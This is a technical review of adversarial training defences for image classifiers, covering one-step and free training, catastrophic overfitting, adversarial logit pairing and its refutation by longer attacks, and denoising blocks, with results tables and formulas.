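Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 50 machines. They replaced half of each machine's batch of 32 images with adversarial versions, made by a single step towards the image's least-likely class. They varied the step size, ε, at random up to 16 levels, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. The table gives accuracy under two attacks aimed at the least-likely class, one with a single step and one with up to 20 small steps.

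| Training | Test attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step adversarial | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The defence looks almost perfect against a one-step attack and lowers clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it hardly helps against an attack with many steps. Kannan and colleagues give the same 1.5% in their later comparison of ImageNet defences. Their top-5 figure (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) also matches the original, at 5.5%, so they probably copied the result instead of attacking the network again.

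A network trained on the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), the single untargeted step of size ε that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of images attacked with FGSM at 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues called this *label leaking*. The correct label determines which way FGSM pushes each pixel, and a single step is so regular that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the correct label. Because of label leaking, they advised against testing defences with FGSM. The network in the table avoided the leak by training on steps towards the least-likely class, but its accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

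Tramèr and colleagues offered a more general explanation. One-step training rewards a low loss at the single point that the one-step attack reaches. A network can earn that reward by being robust everywhere within ε, or by bending its loss surface so that the attack lands somewhere harmless:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{one step}}),\,y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

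Both solutions make the training loss small, so the objective does not favour the one in which the network is actually robust. They called the second a degenerate minimum and found signs of it in the Inception v3 network of Kurakin and colleagues. One-step perturbations computed on that network fooled an undefended network less often than perturbations computed on ordinary networks did. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself as well as making the network more resistant to it.

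Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem with a small change to the attack. They first moved each pixel value 8 levels up or down at random, then took one gradient step of 8 levels. At the same total budget of 16/256, this raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the gradient near the original image.

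The proposed remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, takes some of the adversarial images from other networks that have already finished training. The source rotates from batch to batch between the current network and these fixed ones. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so these images are still useful, and the network in training cannot weaken them by changing its own loss surface. The method worked well against black-box attacks. For Inception v3, the worst error rate under attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, and a larger network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

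White-box attacks still broke these networks. Tramèr and colleagues omitted the figures for multi-step white-box attacks because they resembled those for the earlier network, and Kannan and colleagues later reported 1.3% accuracy at 16/255. Yet ensemble training had reduced the masking, and two gradient steps now worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step. A usable gradient evidently isn't enough for robustness, since the borrowed training images are adversarial for other networks, while a white-box attacker searches for the images that are worst for the network under attack.

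### Two multi-step runs with very different results

Training on stronger attacks failed at first. Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative examples without benefit, and they suspected that the network was too small. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with attacks that began from random starting points. Kannan and colleagues applied that method to ImageNet, training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which they found worked better than adversarial images alone. The resulting network kept 3.9% accuracy at 16/255, which is better than 1.5% but still too low to be a useful defence.

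Later the same year, Xie and colleagues trained two plain ResNets that scored far higher at the same ε, as baselines for a design with added denoising blocks. Their ResNet-152 kept 52.5% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 39.2% after 2,000. Those tests used random targets, which are easier to withstand than an untargeted attack. Under the untargeted attack of Qin and colleagues, a plain ResNet-152 from the same group kept only 6.3%. Still, the 2,000-step targeted attack had almost 70 times as many steps as the training attack, and accuracy did not collapse, falling only slowly between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

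| | First multi-step attempt | Plain ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 |
| Training images | Clean and adversarial | Adversarial only |
| Training attack | Targeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 30 steps of 1 level |
| Images per batch | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Hardware | 53 P100 GPUs | 128 V100 GPUs |
| Training time | About 6 days | 38 hours and 52 hours |
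| Test targets | Random and least-likely, lowest score reported | Random |
| Clean accuracy | About 72% | 62.3% (ResNet-152) |
| Accuracy after at most 10 steps at 16/255 | 3.9% | 49.7% and 52.5% |

So much changed between the two runs that the cause of the gap, which is more than 45 points, is hard to identify. There is direct evidence only for the effect of changing the network, which seems to explain little of the gap. When Kannan and colleagues replaced Inception v3 with ResNet-101, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, though they made this comparison only for networks trained with logit pairing, an additional loss term. Xie and colleagues gained another 2.8 points by moving from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152.

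The test probably accounts for some of the difference, since one group reported the lowest score over several attacks and the other used a single kind. But Shafahi and colleagues cite 3.1% for the first network under a 20-step targeted attack, so that network does appear to have been weak. At first glance, total computing time is a poor explanation. Six days on 53 GPUs is about 7,600 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,700 for ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 was trained on V100s, which are considerably faster.

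Neither group varied the share of clean images, the number of training steps, the batch size or the optimizer in a plain multi-step run while holding the rest fixed. When Kurakin and colleagues increased the share of adversarial images from half of each batch to all of it, accuracy at 16/255 rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%. However, they trained and tested with one-step attacks, which barely revealed the weakness that mattered. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-152's clean accuracy by nearly 17 points, but lowered Inception v3's by only about six from the 78% it reaches with ordinary training. This difference weakly suggests that Inception v3 gained much less robustness because its training included clean images and used shorter attacks, but the two papers' results cannot separate those causes.

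### "Free" training

Few groups had 128 GPUs available. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation by using each backward pass twice. A weight update already carries gradients back through every layer, and continuing to the pixels takes almost no extra computation. Their program uses the same pass to adjust the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. Each pass gives only one attack step, so the program trains on the same batch *m* times in a row, and the perturbation grows as the weights change. The next batch starts from the old perturbation. To keep the total computation constant, the program goes through the dataset 1/*m* as many times.

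Each attack step is slightly out of date because it uses the gradient from before the latest weight update. On CIFAR-10, this did not noticeably reduce robustness. With *m* = 8, the network had 46.2% accuracy at 8/255 under a 100-step attack, compared with 45.3% for a network trained on seven-step PGD, and training took 785 minutes instead of 5,418.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with each batch repeated four times (*m* = 4) kept 43.4% accuracy under an untargeted 100-step attack at 2/255, compared with 0.04% for an ordinary network. Training took about two days on four P100s. More repeats lowered clean accuracy, from 71.2% with two to 58.1% with eight, while robust accuracy peaked at four.

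Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with ordinary two-step PGD at 4/255, keeping the other settings the same. Its robust accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the free version's and its clean accuracy about four points higher, but training took nearly three and a half times as long. Free training on the much deeper ResNet-152 reached 36.0% robust accuracy, close to the two-step ResNet-50's 36.3%.

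### One step from a random start

The success of free training was surprising because each of its updates looks much like a one-step attack, and training with one-step attacks was expected to fail. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked because the inherited perturbation started each attack away from the original image. They therefore tried one-step training with each attack starting at a random point within ε of the image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one-step training from the original image gave 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. With a random start, accuracy was 44.0% for a step size of 8/255 and 46.1% for 10/255, but 0% for 16/255.

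These versions differ in where they leave each pixel value. Suppose the attack raises a value and the limit is 8 levels. A full step from the original image always puts the value at +8. From a random start, a step of 10 takes it to +8 if it began at −2 or higher, which happens about 62% of the time, and otherwise leaves it between +2 and +8. A step of 16 reaches +8 from any start, so the random start has no effect. In both failed versions, every pixel value with room to move ends at plus or minus 8, and the network never trains on smaller changes.

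The random start that Tramèr and colleagues used has a similar limitation. A random move of half the budget followed by a gradient step of the other half leaves each value either unchanged or changed by the full ε. Wong and colleagues compared this method with starting uniformly at random and taking a full step, using ten runs of each on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Tramèr's version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so whether a run succeeded depended largely on chance. The uniform start averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

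For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues added several general speed-ups, including lower-precision arithmetic, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and smaller images early in training. Training took 12 hours on one machine with four consumer GPUs. The table compares this method with the free and two-step methods. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and all the attacks are untargeted. Shafahi and colleagues tested with 100 attack steps, and Wong and colleagues used 50 steps with 10 restarts.

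| Training method | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, *m* = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.4% | About 50 hours, four P100s |
| One step, random start | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 hours, four RTX 2080 Tis |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 4/255 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 hours, four P100s |
| One step, random start | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 hours, four RTX 2080 Tis |
| Two-step PGD | 4/255 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours, four P100s |

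These networks are robust to the attacks in question, unlike the one-step networks of 2016. There is also some proof for small MNIST networks. Wong and colleagues computed their exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 as 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after training with 40-step PGD.

But their claim that one-step training is as effective as PGD training is too strong. When they gave seven-step PGD the same speed-ups on CIFAR-10, it reached 50.7% against 46.1% for one step, in 69 minutes instead of 12. Two steps also did better than one on ImageNet at 4/255, although those two networks also differ in training schedule. A random start makes one-step training workable, but extra steps still add several points. None of these ImageNet results extends to 16/255, the budget Xie and colleagues used to train their ResNets.

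### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also go well for many epochs and then suddenly fail. Robust accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this *catastrophic overfitting*. The network has overfitted to the training attack, so PGD defeats it even on the training images, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on its training images and poorly on new ones. Wong and colleagues suspected that catastrophic overfitting had caused earlier attempts at one-step training to fail, some of which used a learning-rate schedule or number of epochs that made it more likely.

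To test how narrow the surviving robustness is, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, a smaller change in the same direction. The network had learned to classify images at the distance the training attack always used, but it misclassified some that were closer to the original. Kurakin and colleagues noticed something similar in 2016, when they began varying ε at random. Their network still failed against iterative attacks, so varying the step size was not enough on its own in that setting.

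The collapse looks instantaneous in most training logs because researchers usually measure robustness once per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Measured more finely, the drop took about 75 batches. Images whose correct logit had led by the smallest margin tended to fail first.

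Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each update. The averaged network's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but never changed the training loss by more than 7.5%. This fits the two solutions that Tramèr and colleagues described, and adds that no barrier in the training loss separates them. A network can drift from the robust solution to the degenerate one because the training loss does almost nothing to pull it back.

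A short test attack can miss the collapse. After the collapse, Pan measured rising accuracy under three-step PGD, up to 86%, on a network that ten-step PGD defeated. A defender who tested with only three steps would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

### Preventing the collapse

The simplest precaution is to stop training when robust accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues checked for this by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch, and they kept the weights from before the drop. With this check, FGSM training without a random start ended at 38.9% robust accuracy instead of 0%, but clean accuracy was only 71% because training had stopped early.

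Other methods try to keep the gradient trustworthy. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, found that the collapse coincides with a sudden loss of local linearity and added a penalty for it. On CIFAR-10, their best one-step network kept 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.5% for the random-start method and 46.4% for TRADES with ten steps. An epoch took 1.5 minutes instead of 13.2 for TRADES. Some researchers change the attack instead. *SORA* adjusts its step size by treating the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. If the slope after a step of length α₀ is a fraction *v* of the slope before it, the parabola peaks at

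$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

A slope that halves, for example, puts the peak at 2α₀. On a nearly straight surface, *v* is close to 1 and the formula allows long steps, up to a fixed maximum. When the surface starts to bend, the steps shorten. The program then draws a random step between zero and α* for each pixel value, so the network cannot adapt to a single distance. Both slopes come from gradients that one-step training computes anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues report that it prevented the collapse across a range of datasets and architectures with the same settings. Many other methods need retuning for each dataset, which can use up the time that one-step training saves.

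Randomness may not be essential to avoiding the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm that shapes the one-step perturbation, using only a few extra calculations on the gradient. This method avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with 1.02 times the computation of plain FGSM training. With a noisy start and another loss term, it reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

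Pan corrects the drift after it happens. When validation accuracy under PGD falls too far below its best level, the program replaces the weights with their running average and continues training. On CIFAR-10, half the runs of Pan's one-step method collapsed without this reset and none did with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, the method scored slightly higher than a multi-step reference with about half the compute. The reset depends on a suitable training method, however, and failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

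Pan's largest dataset was Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The method beat the best earlier fast method there by 0.59 points, which is encouraging, but full ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger images. For full ImageNet, the results of Wong and colleagues at 2/255 and 4/255 are evidence that one-step training can finish without collapsing. A budget of 16/255 should be harder, because Teymourian and colleagues trace the collapse to perturbations that are both large and fixed in size.

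Timing also matters more at that scale. An epoch in the last phase of the 12-hour ImageNet run took 96 minutes, so a check at the end of each epoch could come more than an hour after the damage. A signal within the epoch could give an earlier warning. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients before and after the attack step, again using quantities that training already produces. In one CIFAR-10 run, the gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly separated from FGSM accuracy. Pan, using a similar comparison with PGD, saw a decline over 200 to 300 batches before the drop.

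## Logit pairing and the longer attack that overturned it

Kannan and colleagues got only 3.9% accuracy from their first multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet. When they added one term to the training loss, accuracy rose to 27.9%, the best white-box result then reported for ImageNet at ε = 16/255. A few months later, Engstrom and colleagues ran a longer attack on a network that Kannan's team had released and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The 27.9% and 0.6% results come from different networks, so the second is only limited evidence about the first.

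### The pairing loss

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label the altered cat photograph "cat". Nothing in the loss links that picture to the particular photograph it came from, as opposed to any other cat. *Adversarial logit pairing* (ALP) adds the link by penalising differences between the two sets of logits. For a batch of *m* photographs *x*ₖ with labels *y*ₖ and altered versions *x*′ₖ, the loss is

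$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_k),y_k\big)+L\big(f_\theta(x'_k),y_k\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(x_k)-f_\theta(x'_k)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses on the clean photograph and on its altered version. Training with only these two terms gives the baseline that scored 3.9%. The third term is the squared difference between the two images' logits, summed over all classes. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

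Kannan and colleagues hoped the penalty would lead the network to rely more on features that survive an attack, such as the position of a cat's ears, and less on the patterns an attacker adds. They compared it to distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs. With logit pairing, a single network learns to give matching outputs for the clean and altered versions of a picture.

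An older method, virtual adversarial training, compares probabilities instead of logits, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't affect the KL divergence, but logit pairing penalises it. Kannan and colleagues suggested this difference as one possible reason pairing worked better in their early trials.

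### The penalty on three logits

Suppose the clean cat photograph again has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for guacamole, and an attack changes them to 3, 1 and 4, so that the network classifies the picture as guacamole. The differences are 2, 2 and −4, and the penalty is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24. The table compares this starting point with three other states that training might reach. The cross-entropy column gives the sum of the losses for "cat" on the clean and attacked pictures.

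| State | Clean logits | Altered logits | Labels | Cross-entropy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5, 3, 0 | 3, 1, 4 | Cat, guacamole | 1.48 | 24 |
| Both sets meet halfway | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 2 | Cat, cat | 0.48 | 0 |
| Clean logits match the altered ones | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 1, 4 | Guacamole, guacamole | 2.70 | 0 |
| Every logit halves | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 2 | Cat, guacamole | 1.48 | 6 |

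The penalty is meant to move the two pictures' logits toward each other. The network could also remove the penalty by classifying both pictures as guacamole, and only the cross-entropy terms discourage that. Halving every logit is more troublesome, because it cuts the penalty by three quarters while the attack still succeeds. It also leaves the total cross-entropy almost unchanged, since the loss rises on the clean picture by about as much as it falls on the altered one.

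Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed that this pull towards small logits is part of the penalty itself. Writing *z* for the clean logits and *z*′ for the altered ones, they expanded the square:

$$\|z-z'\|_2^2=\|z\|_2^2+\|z'\|_2^2-2\,z\cdot z'$$

In the example this is 34 + 26 − 36 = 24. The first two terms penalise large logits whether or not the two sets agree, and only the last term, the inner product, lowers the penalty when they agree. On the altered picture, the penalty acts in the same direction as cross-entropy, raising the cat logit and lowering the guacamole logit. On the clean picture it opposes cross-entropy, lowering cat and raising guacamole, so the network becomes less confident. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Summers and Dinneen recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain just by penalising large logits during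 adversarial training.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so an adversarial image is still misclassified. Any real gain in robustness from the terms that shrink the logits must come from their effect on what else the network learns.

A small penalty can guarantee robustness under one condition. For class *i* to overtake the correct class *y*, the gap between their logits has to close, and the cheapest way is for each logit to move half the distance. The penalty must therefore reach at least

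$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_y-z_i)^2$$

which is 2 for dog and 12.5 for guacamole. If the penalty stayed below 2 for every permitted change to the cat photograph, no attack within ε could change its label. Training checks only the altered versions that its own attack happens to find, however, and a stronger attack may find one with a much larger difference. The thresholds also shrink with the logits. After halving, a penalty of 0.5 is enough for dog to overtake cat, so a low penalty means little without the gaps between the clean logits.

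### Two variants without an attack

Kannan and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the pairing itself and how much from pairing a picture with its own altered version. As a control, they tried *clean logit pairing*, which splits a batch of unaltered photographs into random pairs and penalises the difference within each pair:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}L\big(f_\theta(x_k),y_k\big)+\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m/2}\big\|f_\theta(x_k)-f_\theta(x_{k+m/2})\big\|_2^2$$

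The two photographs usually belong to different classes. If the cat photograph is paired with a picture of guacamole whose logits are 0, 1 and 6, the penalty is 25 + 4 + 36 = 65, and reducing it makes the network's outputs for cats and guacamole more alike. Kannan and colleagues were surprised that this gave high measured robustness on MNIST and SVHN, and it is hard to see why it should help against an attacker.

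They suspected that the network was simply learning to produce smaller logits, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly. They called this *logit squeezing*. With the squared norm as the measure of size, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_k),y_k\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(x_k)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The two penalties are closely related. If μ is the average set of logits over all photographs, and *z* and *z*′ now belong to two photographs drawn independently, then on average

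$$\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|_2^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|z-\mu\|_2^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|z\|_2^2=\mathbb{E}\|z-\mu\|_2^2+\|\mu\|_2^2$$

Clean pairing therefore penalises the logits' spread around their average, and logit squeezing also penalises that average's distance from zero. Neither loss uses altered images, although Kannan and colleagues added random noise to the training images for their best results.

Both variants are attractive because they need no attack during training and so add almost no compute to ordinary training, whereas ALP needs more compute with every attack step. But in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions and, using longer searches, reduced the accuracy of both to 5% or less on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

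### The 27.9% result

For the main ImageNet test, Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 with full adversarial pairing. The white-box score is the lowest across eight kinds of attack, all with perturbations limited to 16/255. Four of these attacks take a single step, and the other four take at most 10 steps of up to 2/255 each.

The black-box column in the table gives accuracy against adversarial images computed on other networks.

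| Training | White-box accuracy | White-box top-5 accuracy | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% | Not listed |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% |
| One-step adversarial training | 1.5% | 5.5% | Not listed |
| Multi-step baseline, clean and adversarial images | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% |

The paper's abstract compares 27.9% with the earlier one-step network's score of 1.5%. The multi-step baseline is the better comparison because it shows that pairing added 24 percentage points to the team's own adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues list 1.5% as the baseline for the method of Mądry and colleagues, but the original table gives 3.9% for the multi-step network. Clean accuracy was about 72%.

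Kannan and colleagues also compared pairing with two methods that make a network less confident and need less computation, this time on a ResNet-101. Label smoothing trains the network to leave some probability for the wrong classes, and mixup trains it on blends of two photographs and their labels. Under PGD, accuracy was 1.6% with label smoothing and 0.1% with mixup, compared with 30.2% for ALP. Less confident outputs alone therefore did not produce ALP's score on ImageNet, even under a short attack. The comparison doesn't show whether ALP's remaining advantage came from real robustness or from making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

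Adversarial images computed on the ALP network also cut the black-box accuracy of a classifier trained with ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. The ALP network's gradients were therefore useful for attacking at least one other classifier, and any masking of them was far from complete.

The evaluation reported the worst result from eight attacks, but all eight stopped within ten steps. A curved loss surface is probably a greater obstacle to such short attacks than the distance they can travel, because they need more steps to correct their course. From random starting points, ten steps of 2 pixel levels in a constant direction use about 86% of the perturbation limit on average, compared with 75% for steps of 1.6, so the attack would come close to full strength on a nearly linear network.

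Kannan and colleagues claimed only that the defence was the best so far. They noted that they had no proof of its true robustness, that later attacks might defeat it, and that such defences were not yet sufficient for real systems. Even their limited claim depended on the ten-step search being good enough.

### Up to a thousand steps

Engstrom and colleagues first used the evaluation code published by Kannan and colleagues. Its PGD attack ran for 20 steps by default, and increasing this to 100 lowered the network's accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack, which ran until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, with a random target class for each image.

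At ε = 16/255, the ALP network gave 98.6% of the attacked images the target label, only 0.6% the correct label, and 0.8% some other label. An ordinary network with no adversarial training also had roughly 0% accuracy, so ALP provided no measurable protection at this ε. The attack succeeded without any special method for getting around the defence.

To see why the search had taken longer, Engstrom and colleagues attacked the same photograph on the ALP network and on the ordinary one, recording the loss at every step. The attack needed more steps to change the label on the ALP network, and the same was true for nearly all images. A ten-step test could therefore count many images as robust when they only took more steps to attack.

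They also plotted the loss around individual test photographs. Each plot shows the loss as height while the photograph is changed in two directions. One follows the sign of the gradient, as a PGD step does. The other is random, raising some pixel values and lowering the rest by the same amount. Around some photographs, the ALP network's loss surface was bumpier than the ordinary network's and had a patch of reduced loss close to the original. Such a patch can delay an untargeted attack without stopping it.

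The plots are consistent with the slow convergence, but they are weaker evidence than the attack itself. Each shows a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, and Engstrom and colleagues said only that ALP "sometimes" produced this shape. The masking was also fairly mild, since the gradients still led to adversarial images if the attacker followed them for long enough.

Mosbach and colleagues found that another network released by Kannan and colleagues, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, also withstood short attacks better than long ones. Under a random-target attack with 10 steps of 2 levels at ε = 16, the same limits as in the original ImageNet tests, it kept 31.8% accuracy. With 400 steps of 4 levels it kept 10.0%, and adding 100 restarts reduced this to 3.6%. The short attack alone would have seemed to confirm the published ImageNet result.

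### Three departures from the min-max objective

Min-max training uses only the worst permitted version of each image. ALP differs from this in three ways, any of which might help explain the failure.

ALP includes clean photographs in the loss, which helps to preserve clean accuracy. But the network can then lower its total loss by improving on unaltered pictures, which an attacker has no reason to leave unaltered. Engstrom and colleagues wrote the ALP loss in a form that takes this further:

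$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where *D* measures the distance between the two sets of logits. This version has no cross-entropy term for the altered picture. The network learns the altered picture's label only indirectly, because its logits should resemble those of the clean picture.

The pairing term is itself a departure, because the attack and the penalty optimize different quantities. In virtual adversarial training, the attack searches for the change that most increases the KL divergence, and training then reduces it. In ALP, the attack searches for a change that raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, while training reduces the distance between logits. The attack may therefore miss a permitted change that moves the logits much further. Training can also easily lower the penalty by shrinking the logits without correcting the predicted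 label, as the three-class example showed.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised ALP for training on targeted attacks, because such an attack may push an image only toward its current target. Mosbach and colleagues found some support for this criticism on Tiny ImageNet. With equal shares of clean and adversarial training images and no pairing, untargeted training gave 17.9% accuracy under their strongest random-target attack, compared with 9.4% for training on least-likely targets. When all the training images were adversarial, untargeted training did worse, with 12.5% against 16.3%, so the effect of the target depends on the rest of the training setup.

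Engstrom and colleagues did not retrain the ImageNet network with one departure removed at a time, so their experiment does not show which of the three mattered most. Clean images in the loss probably do not fully explain the difference between short and long attacks, because the same team's multi-step baseline also used them and scored badly even against a ten-step attack. The pairing term is a more plausible cause. If the training attack is short, a network can reduce the penalty by making that attack end at a harmless image, even though a longer attack would reach a damaging one. One-step training had already produced an extreme case of this problem.

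### Which network failed

Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. When Engstrom's team reported the result privately, Kannan's team accepted it but replied that the figures in the paper came from different, unreleased networks. Those networks differ from the released one in several respects, and Kannan's team was still investigating them at the time of the re-test.

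| | Networks behind the published figures | Network in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception v3 (27.9%) and ResNet-101 (30.2%) | ResNet-50, version 2 |
| Images | ImageNet; Inception v3 normally takes 299 × 299 pixels | ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels |
| Training images in the cross-entropy loss | Clean and adversarial | Clean only |
| Longest attack | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
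| Accuracy under targeted attack at 16/255 | 27.9% and 30.2% | 0.6% |

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) also lists the ImageNet ALP network as a ResNet-50. Dong, Fu and colleagues took the trained networks and code from the original teams, so later comparisons have used the released version too. For their plots of accuracy against ε, they ran the basic iterative white-box attack for 20 steps. Engstrom and colleagues found 20 steps too few for this network, so a score from that attack alone could make it look more robust than it is.

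The smaller images are a poor explanation for the collapse. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, about a twenty-second of the number in a 299 × 299 image. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, more values tend to give an attacker more room at the same ε, so on image size alone the released network should have been easier to defend. The comparison is only suggestive, because shrinking a photograph also removes detail that helps to identify the object, and the networks had different designs.

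The training recipe is a more serious difference. Mosbach and colleagues pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested pairing with clean images only, whereas the logit pairing paper mainly recommended combining it with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own Tiny ImageNet networks on least-likely targets and measured accuracy under their strongest attack. Accuracy was 0.8% for pairing with clean images alone and 13.5% for the recommended mixture, compared with 9.4% for the same mixture without pairing. The recommended recipe may therefore retain some robustness where the released one has almost none, but the gain of about four points is much smaller than the 24 points claimed on ImageNet.

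The re-test shows that the released network is not robust at 16/255 and that the original search budget was too small to support the published figure. It does not establish the true accuracy under attack of the unreleased Inception v3 and ResNet-101 networks. Their scores of 27.9% and 30.2% are still upper bounds from attacks of at most ten steps, and a longer attack could lower them slightly or almost to zero.

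No later test of those networks seems to have appeared. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Kannan and colleagues' paper as a 2018 preprint, with no journal or conference in that entry. Summers and Dinneen, who later developed logit pairing further, accepted that ALP had failed on ImageNet under long attacks but noted that the re-test had not refuted its gains on smaller datasets.

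## Changes to the network: denoising blocks, smooth activations and transformers

Unlike logit pairing, which added a term to the training loss of a standard network, the methods in this section kept ordinary adversarial training and changed the network's layers. Reported scores rose steadily, but much of the rise came from better training procedures, and the standard test changed over the same period.

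### Noise in the feature maps

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids called *feature maps*. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position in the picture. The ℓ∞ limit applies to the pixels, not these maps. Xie and colleagues looked at maps from the middle of an ordinary ResNet-50 for a photograph of a digital clock. On the clean photograph, the strong responses were mostly on meaningful parts of the picture. After an attack at ε = 16/255 changed the label to "space heater", strong responses also appeared in irrelevant regions.

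Xie and colleagues proposed filtering this noise out inside the network. Earlier defences had filtered the pixels, sometimes with steps that have no usable gradient, and white-box attackers got past those steps by approximating the gradient. The new filters are differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through them directly. The evidence for the noise itself is only visual. Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to measure because adding a filter tends to change the size of every feature in the network.

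Their best filter was *non-local means*, an older technique for cleaning up photographs. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of features at position *j*, *f* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and 𝒞 is a normalising factor. In the "Gaussian" version, the weights are

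$$f(x_i,x_j) = \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)\right), \qquad \mathcal{C}(x)=\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)$$

where θ and φ are learned linear maps and *d* is the number of features at each position. Positions with similar features therefore tend to get large weights.

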